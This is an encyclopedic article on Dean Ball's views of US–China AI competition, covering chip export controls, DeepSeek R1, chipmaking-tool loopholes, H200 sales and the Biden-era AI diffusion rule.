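# Dean Ball's Hyperdimensional on export controls, DeepSeek and US–China AI competition

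## Dean Ball and his view of the AI contest with China

Dean Woodley Ball is an American writer on AI policy and the author of the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*. He drafted much of the Trump administration's AI strategy and now works at OpenAI. He has written about China and chips while holding several different jobs, so it matters when he wrote each piece.

According to Ball's *Biography*, he began writing as a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, after years of working largely on state and local policy at think tanks and foundations. In mid-April 2025 he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He left on 11 August, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, and went to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank on the American right. In June 2026 he announced in Hyperdimensional's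 *That Untravell'd World* that he would join OpenAI on 6 July as Head of Strategic Futures. He keeps a nonresident post at FAI and wrote that nobody at OpenAI approves or edits his newsletter.

His best-known work from government is America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released on 23 July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". Ball was its main staff drafter. The plan covers what the executive branch can do without new laws. *Dean Ball*, a critical profile by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, highlights the plan's support for federal deregulation, pressure against state AI laws, faster adoption of AI in federal agencies and quicker data center construction. The plan also promotes exports of American AI to friendly countries.

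Ball looked back on the plan in June 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He described the aim as American primacy, best achieved by growing the world economy and bringing other countries in. He thought the plan never quite tied this together and read more like three dozen separate objectives. He estimated that, as a to-do list, it was 30 to 40 percent done after eleven months, but added that senior officials had in some ways departed from its spirit.

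### Chips, weights and the first controls

AI chips are processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, that do the arithmetic behind large AI models. Developers need them for training and inference. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and for the largest models it takes tens of thousands of chips working together. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the think tank CSIS, puts the number used to train GPT-4 at roughly 25,000 GPUs and reports estimates that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. Inference is running the trained model to answer users, and it takes more computing power with every additional user and every longer answer. People in the field call the computing power available for training or inference "compute".

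A developer can publish a model's weights or keep them secret and sell access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and modify it, and the developer cannot take it back. Distillation is a cheap way to train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model ends up better than if it had learned from the original data alone. Ball (2025) explained in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* that this is because the larger model already contains a richer representation of that data. A company short of chips can therefore come close to matching a rival's model without repeating the rival's training run.

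The United States uses export controls, rules that forbid or license sales abroad, to limit China's access to the hardware. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licenses for sales to China of the most capable AI chips and certain chipmaking tools. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia then slowed the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and offered the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Ball calls this a flaw in the 2022 rule, since they performed nearly as well as the chips officials had meant to block.

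In October 2023 the bureau closed the gap by also counting a chip's total processing performance and its performance density (roughly, performance for its size), and Nvidia again designed weaker chips. For about a year before that, Chinese firms could lawfully buy chips close to the best available. DeepSeek, the lab whose R1 model startled Washington in January 2025, was one of the buyers.

### "The Bitter Lessons"

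Ball set out his general view of the contest in Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* on 14 November 2025, three months after he left government. He thinks "race" is a bad metaphor because a race has boundaries and a finish line. The Space Race had the Moon as its finish line, but he argues that nobody, including OpenAI and both governments, can say where AI is going. He prefers to picture two ships on the open sea, bound for a place that neither crew can properly imagine. Both crews suspect that it is better to arrive first, and he thinks they are probably right.

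Ball admits that this fits poorly with a strategy called "Winning the Race", a title he doesn't love. His more accurate alternative, "unbounded, multi-dimensional, technological, scientific, and economic competition", would not have fitted on the cover, and he says he is confident that the relevant officials understand the difference.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how, after the release of ChatGPT, the idea spread through American policy circles that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever got there first. That dominance is doubtful if the race has no finish line. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years. Ball seems to agree at least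 in part. He says that a plan to build AGI first and use it to set up a permanent American-led order rests on contestable assumptions, and he names "Dario and Leopold", meaning Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He also thinks it unhelpful to say such things in public, because they frighten people.

Ball also objects to the metaphor because the two countries have different goals. The American economy, he writes, is increasingly a "highly leveraged bet on deep learning", the method of training large neural networks behind current AI. The "bitter lesson" of his title comes from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that, over decades, general methods that exploit more computing power had beaten methods that build in human expertise, which was bitter for the experts. Ball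 says American strategy is based on this lesson. Its premises are that advanced AI is possible soon and will matter enormously, and that compute counts for more than data, clever architectures or scaffolding (the software that engineers wrap around a model to make it useful). Ball thinks this is a very good bet. AI companies, cloud providers and banks placed most of it, and the Trump administration added to it at the margin.

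One commenter under the post doubted that America had gone all in. The commenter pointed out that interest rates and growth expectations had hardly moved, and that the chipmaker TSMC was still using most of its leading production lines for mobile phone chips. That seems a fair correction to the rhetoric, though it doesn't undermine the contrast with China.

China, in Ball's reading, is not "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is near and will change everything. He sees a strategy with three parts:

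- Embodied AI: robots, drones, self-driving cars and other hardware with AI inside.
- Fast-following: staying a little behind the American frontier, especially with open-weight models, which eat into the profits of American labs and blunt the export controls, because anyone in the world with chips can do the inference.
- Adoption now: the data pipelines and adjustments that make today's models work in businesses and above all in factories.

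The first two support each other. A company that makes lawnmowers or drones can't train a frontier model, but it can put a cheap open one in its product. Ball calls the whole approach sensible and notes that each country has picked the strategy that suits it, since America is good at software, cloud computing and financial engineering, while China is good at mass manufacturing.

Ball says bluntly that Chinese firms make better batteries and better actuators (the motors and joints that move a robot), and he thinks America could soon lose its remaining lead in robotics, which is in software. American self-driving cars drive better, he says, but Chinese ones are nicer to sit in and cost less. He traces China's advantages to basic, unglamorous manufacturing that American firms were happy to outsource and Chinese firms then built on. He sees no solution except rebuilding that manufacturing base,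 which will take many years. He would make robotics a high priority for the money the administration raises through trade deals, and data centers a low one because they already have plenty. By June 2026 he saw the problem as more urgent, telling The Cognitive Revolution that he had shortened his estimate for solving dexterous robotic manipulation to about eight months because of progress in AI models that simulate the physical world.

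Ball still prefers the American strategy. American companies lead in models, chips and cloud infrastructure, and he expects advanced AI to reach the world as something like a new operating system, a kind of product American firms know how to sell. He thinks people overrate Chinese progress on benchmarks and open-weight models as a source of geopolitical strength, and underrate habit, network effects, good interfaces and the pull of an established platform.

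Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 what would happen if a fast follower stayed four months behind the Americans. The labs would have four months to sell an exclusive model before a free one undercut it, and defenders would have the same four months before every terrorist and rogue state had the capability too. If customers are as reluctant to switch as Ball thinks, the labs could bear the competition, but the security problem would remain.

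### How well the reading of China holds up

The first comment under Hyperdimensional's essay came from Paul Triolo, a longtime analyst of Chinese technology policy. He agreed that China is not AGI-pilled, and said he had spent a lot of time there looking for signs that it was. But he thought it was a mistake to see the open-weight models as a plan from Beijing. He said that DeepSeek led the move to open weights, that most other Chinese labs followed because they were short of compute, and that DeepSeek's success surprised Chinese bureaucrats as much as it surprised Silicon Valley. If that is right, open weights, one of Ball's three pillars, are partly an adaptation to American export controls, and Washington should be slow to read them as an attack.

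Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab raises a harder problem for Ball's view. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions exploring paths to AGI and distinguishes it from general-purpose large models, so translators can no longer dismiss the Chinese term as meaning only "general-purpose AI". Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* also describes a theory that recurs among Chinese founders and scientists. A model learns to predict how the physical world responds to its actions, engineers put it in a robot, and the results of the robot's actions are used to train it further. In this theory, embodied AI, which Ball had listed as what China pursues instead of AGI, is a route to AGI. The idea has also reached China's top leaders. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who sees AGI as machines that act in and adapt to the physical world, briefed a Politburo study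 session chaired by Xi Jinping.

Qian also warns against expecting Chinese companies to describe their work in American terms. In February 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 percent of its newly committed code. People in San Francisco would call that a step toward AI that improves itself, but MiniMax made no such claim.

Even so, Qian concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". AGI does not appear in the Five-Year Plan's executive summary, and concrete deployment targets still come first in the government's AI agenda for 2026. Ball's description of official priorities is therefore still fairly accurate, but his account of what Chinese labs are working toward looks too simple, even with his hedge, "at least not yet". In a December 2025 interview that Qian quotes, Ball said "thank god" that China did not seem AGI-pilled. He warned that a country that becomes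 AGI-pilled late finds it harder to catch up, and that dangerous outcomes are then very possible.

His reading also challenges the usual case for chip controls. As CSIS sets it out, controls are one half of a two-part strategy to restrict China's supply of compute, widen the American lead and reach AGI first. That strategy works best against a rival trying to train the largest possible model. If China mostly wants robots, busy factories and good copies of earlier American models, then denying it giant training clusters affects the part of the contest its leaders care about least. The copies also seem to be following the originals sooner. The Asia Society puts the gap between American and Chinese frontier models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14.

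Ball gave a partial answer in January 2025, ten months before "The Bitter Lessons". He wrote that the controls were meant to deny China the computing base it would need to serve AI to millions of people, and were never likely to stop one Chinese company from matching one benchmark. A China intent on adoption needs a lot of inference, so by this reasoning the controls still constrain it. But his later remark about open models partly weakens this argument. Controls can limit what Chinese firms run in Chinese data centers, but they don't stop a customer in Brazil from running a Chinese model on American chips.

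### A structural conflict

At the end of "The Bitter Lessons", Ball writes that the two countries' strategies are complementary, and that it was once possible to believe each could follow its strengths and both would grow richer. He now thinks this is impossible, and says the two countries are in a "structural conflict" that Americans must accept as one more bitter lesson.

He asserts this more than he argues it, though the essay contains some material for an argument: Chinese manufacturing has moved up from parts to strategic goods, cheap Chinese models cut into American profits, and both sides believe in arriving first. Triolo replied that the idea of an unavoidable conflict depends on assumptions about where AI ends up, which Ball had just called questionable, so there ought to be more room to collaborate. He had argued at greater length against treating the contest as zero-sum in *A Costly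 Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review. Another commenter, who linked to an essay on Steven Adler's newsletter as "my own take", welcomed the attack on the race metaphor but drew a tougher conclusion, that America would eventually have to stop China from building uncontrolled superintelligence, even if America got there first, and should invest now in control and verification.

No reply from Ball to Triolo appears under the post. His comments elsewhere suggest that "structural" still leaves room for negotiation. In December 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that Donald Trump might be the most dovish president on China for quite some time, and more willing to make a deal than Joe Biden had been. In the same interview he called human oversight of automated weapons the most tractable area for international collaboration. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a post he wrote as an OpenAI employee,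 Ball (2026) says that no society can answer the hardest questions about AI alone, though he does not mention China there.

Triolo has the stronger argument on AGI. If nobody knows where the pursuit of AGI will lead, it is hard to see how Ball can know that the two countries can't pursue it in harmony. Ball's claim is stronger when applied to industry, because both countries want to make the world's robots and cars and would be at odds over that even if AGI never came.

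### China as an argument about state laws

Ball also uses competition with China in his arguments about American regulation. On 28 January 2025, the day after DeepSeek's success helped push Nvidia's share price down 17 percent, Ball, then still at Mercatus, published an article on R1 in Lawfare, a journal of law and national security. He spends most of the article telling readers not to panic about DeepSeek. Near the end he turns to the state of American regulation, which he finds "even more troubling".

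Ball took the Chinese model as a warning, but he saw a larger danger to American leadership in domestic policy. Analysts expected as many as a thousand AI bills in state legislatures that year. He worried most about "algorithmic discrimination" bills, under debate in at least a dozen states, which would require risk assessments and paperwork from AI developers and the businesses that use their systems. Colorado had already passed one, and its governor, Jared Polis, had complained about its complexity in his signing statement. The Texas version would have created an AI regulator with power to write binding rules. Ball expected California and New York to respond with regulators of their own, leaving every company with different rules in each state. Without federal action, he wrote, the states would lay the foundations of American AI policy within a year, and if they did it badly, talk of the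 end of American dominance might become "a bit more realistic".

People often extend this argument to AI safety rules. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated how much such rules would reduce America's lead. He considered California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if so. He guessed that the testing would cost a big lab $25 million, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that delay and complexity would raise the total to about 1 percent of the training cost, and he allowed another 1 percent for the next round of laws. America has about ten times China's compute, so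 under these rules it could still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best. The inputs are rough, but even if training cost a tenth of what he guessed, the testing would add only 1 percent.

Alexander and Ball disagree less than this suggests. Alexander thinks the Colorado law could hurt the US, because it applies to schools, hospitals and small businesses that use AI, and China hopes to win on adoption. He notes that his account of Chinese strategy is close to Ball's. He also lists Ball's proposal for a federal law, which would override state laws, with SB 53 and RAISE as having much the same requirements. With his calculation, Alexander answers the claim that safety rules will hand China the lead, but he leaves out the cost of complying with many different versions of the rules at once, which bothered Ball most.

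The patchwork of state AI laws has so far looked less harmful than Ball feared, at least on frontier safety. By June 2026 he was speaking warmly of the states as laboratories for policy. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois were converging, and that the real patchwork problem was messier laws such as Illinois's ban on AI mental-health services.

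Alexander also draws a comparison with chip sales to China. He cites calculations by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the sales under discussion when he wrote would shrink the American compute advantage from between ten and thirty times to about two. Next to that, an extra 1 or 2 percent on the cost of a training run is negligible, and he wonders why so many people who argue against safety laws by pointing to China say little about the chips.

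## DeepSeek R1 and the case for controls on chips and chipmaking tools

DeepSeek, which the hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in 2023, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of thought before it answers. It matched or came close to o1, OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time, on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), AIME (an advanced math competition) and Codeforces (competitive programming). Ball put o1's price at 27 times R1's. By 26 January DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded on Apple's App Store, and on 27 January Nvidia's stock fell 17 percent.

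The American chip controls were then more than two years old, and many people concluded that they had failed. Ball argued in Lawfare the next day that they had not, and that R1 made them more relevant.

### What the $5.5 million bought

Much of the shock came from DeepSeek's claim that it had spent $5.5 million on training. Ball pointed out that this was the cost of v3, the language model that DeepSeek later turned into R1, and that nobody outside the company knew what R1 itself had cost. The $5.5 million was also a marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more training run for a company that already has the chips, data center and staff. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* adds that the figure leaves out preliminary experiments. American executives who cite costs of hundreds of millions of dollars are probably including all of these expenses, so their figures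 aren't comparable to DeepSeek's.

Even taken at face value, the figure was slightly above the trend in training costs. According to Just Security, better algorithms alone halve the cost of training a given model about every eight months. Hardware has also become cheaper, so the final training run for a model as good as GPT-4 should have cost about $3 million by early 2025.

Ball (2025) made the same point in his newsletter post *Novus Ordo Seclorum* on 30 January. He recalled predicting in September 2024 that a Chinese lab would replicate o1 within a few months, so R1 hadn't surprised him much, though the panic over it had. He put gains in algorithmic efficiency at 400 to 500 percent a year and gains in chip performance at about 130 percent, and wrote that "the shocking thing is that this is the trend we are on." His rate for algorithms is well above Just Security's, which works out at about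 180 percent a year, but v3 looks ordinary at either rate.

If the computing power needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, a lab with a fixed stock of chips will soon match last year's best models, whatever the US government does. R1 is therefore weak evidence for or against the controls.

### The argument in Lawfare

Ball's argument begins with how reasoning models work. A lab takes an ordinary language model, gives it hard problems in math, science and coding, and rewards it for correct answers. With enough practice and enough room to write, the model gets more answers right and starts to check and revise its own work without being programmed to. The method consists of a few ideas and some code, and it didn't need enormous amounts of compute at that early stage, which OpenAI researchers compared to the days of GPT-2 in 2019. Washington can reduce China's computing power,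 but it can't stop good Chinese researchers from finding the same algorithm, because discovery, Ball wrote, "can be neither export controlled nor monopolized".

DeepSeek also had good hardware. Its A800s and H800s have slower links, which is a handicap when thousands of chips train one model together, but skilled engineers can partly work around this. Ball concluded that DeepSeek had trained on chips very similar to those OpenAI used for o1. R1 therefore shows what a Chinese lab could do under the flawed rules of 2022, but very little about the stricter rules of October 2023.

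Distillation is another shortcut for followers. DeepSeek's v3 frequently identified itself as a model made by OpenAI, and Ball thought there was a strong chance that DeepSeek had trained it on OpenAI outputs.

These premises support his view that the real target of the controls is China's "AI computing ecosystem", its capacity to serve AI at scale, rather than any one company's benchmark score. He argued that productivity gains and military strength come from serving a model widely, not from having it stored on a disk. He described compute as "a bit like energy" because having more almost never hurts. Reasoning models strengthen the point because their long answers take more compute to generate. Ball expected a future "o5" to need far more compute to run than o1 or o3.

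Ball added that Nvidia's new Blackwell chips had only just begun to reach data centers, and that as they spread, the gap between the American and Chinese frontiers "could widen yet again".

The article mentions that DeepSeek had also released small distilled versions of R1 that ran on a good consumer laptop, which counts against Ball's conclusion. If distillation reduces the computing power needed to run models as well as to build them, a country needs fewer chips to serve them. Ball's comparison with energy suggests a possible reply, which CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* spells out. The Jevons paradox is that people often use more of a resource in total when they can use it more efficiently. That is plausible for AI, but it is a claim about future demand that R1 could not confirm or refute.

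### Two other readings of R1

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, defended the controls on similar grounds. In *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, he noted that DeepSeek had trouble serving its app to the wave of new users, and thought this was probably because of the compute reasoning models need when people use them. We would expect such a compute shortage if Ball's argument is right. Brundage wanted tighter controls, and more funding and technical support for the Bureau of Industry and Security.

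But he expected less from the policy than Ball's talk of an ecosystem might suggest. He argued that China has enough of the scale and skill needed for advanced AI to go far, and that it is too far along in chip manufacturing, and too determined, for anything short of a ruinous war to stop it. Controls could leave America with better models and more capacity to serve them, he thought, but not a monopoly. He therefore called for both controls and cooperation on dangerous capabilities, alignment and rules for military AI.

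Yasir Atalan of CSIS drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same facts. He wrote that R1 appeared "contrary to what export controls promised" and showed how quickly China could innovate around hardware restrictions. Three other Chinese labs announced models to rival o1 before the Lunar New Year, and he thought the government had probably orchestrated the timing. That is hard to reconcile with Paul Triolo's account, in which DeepSeek surprised Chinese officials too. Atalan wanted more targeted controls instead of blanket ones, and better enforcement against the black market.

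Yet Atalan also wrote that inference would probably remain a bottleneck and keep China from offering its AI services to the whole world. So he agreed with Ball and Brundage about what the controls do, but disagreed about what the controls were supposed to achieve. R1 showed that the controls had failed if they were meant to keep Chinese models well behind, but not if they were meant to limit how widely China could use such models.

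### What would count against the controls

The complaint that the controls lack an agreed purpose is an old one. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that people in Washington could unite behind anything that hurt China without agreeing on what the controls were for or how to tell whether they were working.

Ball at least gives export controls a testable purpose. It would count against them if Chinese firms closed the gap in total compute while Washington enforced its rules, if Chinese companies served advanced models as widely as American ones, or if foreign customers chose to build on Chinese chips. On his account, an impressive Chinese model doesn't count against them, which makes his position easy to hold.

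Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* defends the controls by treating Chinese developers' turn to inferior chips and rented foreign ones as direct evidence that the controls create the intended friction. The argument has some merit, since friction costs money. But if both shortages and the difficulty of getting around them count as evidence that the policy works, it is hard to say what would count as evidence that it has failed. By Ball's standard, the rented chips must count as Chinese compute, because a Chinese company can train and serve models with them.

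### The gap since R1

The gap between American and Chinese models did not clearly widen as Blackwell chips spread. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the American frontier, on a par with GPT-5. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam and estimates each model's ability together with the difficulty of each task. Its results depended heavily on the kind of test:

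| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition math) | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (CAISI's private programming test) | 44% | 78% |

V4 looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance and included non-public tests, so its estimate deserves more weight.

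Other measurements from 2026 show a smaller gap. Stanford's AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model leading by 2.7 percent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). A percentage lead is a poor guide to how many months it would take to close, though. Britain's AI Security Institute measured the gap in months and found that recent open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*. The two models it named, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are both Chinese. Then in July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 upset the comforting estimate of six to 12 months.

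A year and a half after Ball's article, the gap was about the same or smaller. He had only said that it could widen, and this is an imperfect test because Chinese labs got newer American chips by smuggling and renting them. Still, Blackwell had not restored a comfortable American lead in models.

In chips, however, the US has a large lead. David Feith told Congress in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lagged Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Volume matters as much as quality, and CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that Huawei's total output of computing power will fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. Feith and CFR both argue for keeping the controls, and their 2027 figures are forecasts based on company roadmaps and production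 estimates, but both forecasts show the gap widening.

Ball's forecast about the frontier has therefore held up less well than his argument about the ecosystem. A lab can build one excellent model with a small share of the chips a country needs to put AI into everyday use. But there is some evidence against the ecosystem argument too. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* notes that a recent model from Zhipu, built with Huawei chips, was much cheaper to use than comparable American ones. CAISI also found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. Low prices don't prove that a company could serve a billion people, but they would be surprising if the industry were severely short of compute.

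The best estimate of how much policy matters comes from *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026. Rhodium compared all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, and estimated the American advantage under two policies. In one, President Trump makes deals and lets Chinese firms rent compute from American cloud companies. In the other, the government enforces controls on renting and smuggling and revokes the licenses for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

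| US policy | Advantage in 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deals with China | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Rhodium thinks a muddled outcome between these two scenarios is more likely than either. The scenarios support Ball's view that controls can greatly affect the size of China's computing base. But in the strict scenario, China's own chip production matters more than any other factor by 2030. How many chips China can make depends on its chipmaking tools, which Ball discussed in his testimony to Congress.

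### Chipmaking tools

Ball had worried about this for some time. Soon after he left the White House in August 2025, he said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan* that many critics and Biden officials had been "weirdly complacent" about China's chip industry. In his view, they focused so much on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the hardest step in making the best chips, that they assumed China could never make such chips without it. Ball thought there might be other ways to make them. He also expected China to accept tiny profit margins and make up in volume what it lacked in quality.

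On 20 November 2025, six days after "The Bitter Lessons", Ball testified before a subcommittee of the House Foreign Affairs Committee as a senior fellow at FAI. In *Export Control Loopholes*, Ball (2025) praised Trump for persuading the Dutch government in 2019 to block sales to China of EUV machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. He called the American rules for American toolmakers sound and said the gaps were mostly in what allied countries let their own companies sell.

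The biggest gap is in immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the generation of machines before EUV. ASML makes nearly all of these as well. The same machine can print older 28-nanometer chips and the near-frontier 7-nanometer chips that American controls cover. The Dutch government restricts many DUV machines but lets certain Chinese firms buy models such as the NXT:1980i to make older chips. Ball said that once the machines are in China, the buyers stockpile them or move them to advanced production lines. He testified that every AI chip Huawei makes depends on these machines, as does all of China's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

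The other problem is that American rules largely forbid Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from selling China their advanced tools for etching, deposition, cleaning and measurement, while Japan's Tokyo Electron can sell China tools that do the same jobs. Foreign toolmakers' sales to China jumped after the American controls began. Ball called this "the worst of both worlds" because America loses the revenue and China still gets the technology.

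Subcomponents are a third gap in the controls. American and allied firms are allowed to sell China many of the specialized parts used in chipmaking machines, including some parts of EUV machines, and Chinese companies can use them to build their own machines.

Ball also discussed older, cheap chips, which accounted for most of the shortages that held up car production during the pandemic. He compared Chinese control of their supply to Beijing's recent controls on rare earths, but left it to the committee to decide whether to restrict tools for making these chips.

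Ball first proposed diplomacy to bring Dutch and Japanese export rules into line with American ones. If that failed in the near term, he wanted Washington to use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to foreign-made goods that contain American technology or are directly produced from it. Washington can credibly threaten to do this because so many chipmaking tools rely on American parts and designs. But using the rule would overrule allied governments on their own companies' exports, and Ball did not estimate how much goodwill the US could lose or how much retaliation it could face.

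The existing limits already appear to be hampering Chinese chipmaking. The Asia Society estimates that a 5-nanometer-class process costs 40 to 50 percent more at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, than at TSMC, with about a third of the yield of working chips. This is compatible with Ball's point about DUV machines, since China makes its chips badly and expensively but could hardly make them at all without ASML. Brundage's doubt still applies. If China is too far along to be stopped, tighter rules on tools would mainly delay it. Rhodium's two figures for 2030 show how much that delay could matter.

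### Selling H20s and H200s

Ball told the subcommittee that controls on AI chips were "not my focus today". In his written testimony, he did describe a trade-off, which is that the controls threaten to deny Nvidia and AMD the worldwide base of software and developers that supports their technology lead. He left that passage out of his spoken statement, which he posted the next day in *Artifacts of a Busy Week*. In January he had valued the controls because they kept China from building a computing ecosystem, but by November he was also considering the damage they could do to America's.

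Ball had said more about chip sales in an interview around September 2025, soon after leaving government. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* recounts that the Trump administration banned exports of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again four months later in return for a 15 percent fee. Beijing then blocked the chip and told Chinese firms to buy Huawei's instead. Nvidia was meanwhile preparing the B30A, which had half the performance of its best chip.

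In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Ball said there was "a legitimate case" for selling China more chips, which he attributed to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The argument is that if Chinese companies depend on American chips, China's own chipmakers get less business and find it harder to flood the world market later. Ball called this a very reasonable strategy, but only if Washington strengthened controls on chipmaking tools at the same time and published a formula for chip sales. The formula would let American firms sell China a fixed quantity of a chip that was some fixed percentage better than China's best, so that everyone knew roughly what share of TSMC's output was going there. When the interviewer suggested giving American buyers first refusal, Ball liked the idea but thought lawyers would find a way around it.

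The Action Plan had taken no position on which chips to control. According to Ball, it called only for the government to enforce its rules evenly around the world, whatever they were, and to explore ways to verify where chips end up.

In December 2025, after both the interview and the testimony, Trump approved sales of the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security followed in January with a rule allowing case-by-case licenses for chips up to that level. The Institute for Progress estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. The rule sets a performance ceiling, as Ball wanted, but case-by-case review gives businesses much less certainty than a published formula. The tighter controls on chipmaking tools, which he had made part of the bargain, were still only a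 proposal when he testified.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) quotes Rush Doshi, a former China official at the National Security Council, who called the choice "possibly decisive in the AI race", though Carnegie itself thought the effect would depend on what the administration did next. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued that hardware controls alone would not stop China from developing advanced AI. Members of Congress leaned towards controls, and in April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a range of export control bills.

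The sales went slowly. By May 2026 Washington had cleared ten Chinese firms to buy H200s, but Beijing had not yet approved the purchases, according to PC Gamer's *The US has approved the sale of Nvidia H200 chips*. In July the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish think tank, named Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance among the firms involved. FDD (2026) argued that the sales were not making China more dependent on American technology, and warned that even small shipments could help China's military.

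Beijing's behavior is a problem for the argument, which Ball called legitimate, that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American suppliers. This works only if China accepts that dependence, and its government turned away the H20 and hesitated over the H200 while pushing firms toward Huawei. If Chinese firms buy American chips only until Huawei can supply them, the sales relieve the shortage that Ball's Lawfare article gave as the main reason for controls. H200s are also well suited to serving large models, and he had said that the benefits of AI come from serving them.

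## The AI diffusion rule, its withdrawal and the plan to export American AI

The controls of 2022 and 2023 limited which AI chips Nvidia could sell to China, but Chinese companies could still use better chips in other countries. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast episode from January 2025, said that AI chips, unlike missiles, can be used remotely from anywhere. Chinese firms could also route orders through places such as Singapore. A week before leaving office, the Biden administration responded with a rule that covered nearly the whole world.

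### What the rule required

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI diffusion rule on 13 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply. According to the Congressional Research Service, the rule sorted countries into three tiers:

- Tier 1, the United States and 18 close partners, needed no licenses.
- Tier 2, most of the world, could buy chips within limits.
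- Tier 3, which included China, Russia and North Korea, faced a presumption that the bureau would refuse a license.

The limits for tier 2 used a measure called total processing performance, which is twice the number of multiply-add operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. An Nvidia H100 does about 495 trillion 16-bit multiply-adds a second, so it scores about 15,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), the exception for small orders, allows each buyer 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

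Larger orders needed a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that officials would lean towards approving applications until a country had used up its allocation, and then refuse them. Small orders did not count against the allocation. Ball put each country's allocation at 50,000 H100s or their equivalent, about twice the number of chips used to train GPT-4, though H100s are better chips. He described this as a yearly cap, but the bureau's announcement describes a running total.

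Companies that run data centers could get a general authorization instead of applying for a license each time. A "national" authorization let a company that met security standards and restrictions on use build in specified countries, up to 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 on Ball's figures. A "universal" authorization let companies from the United States and certain allies build almost anywhere, but they had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and those allied countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million chips could therefore put up to 70,000 in Malaysia, but had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States.

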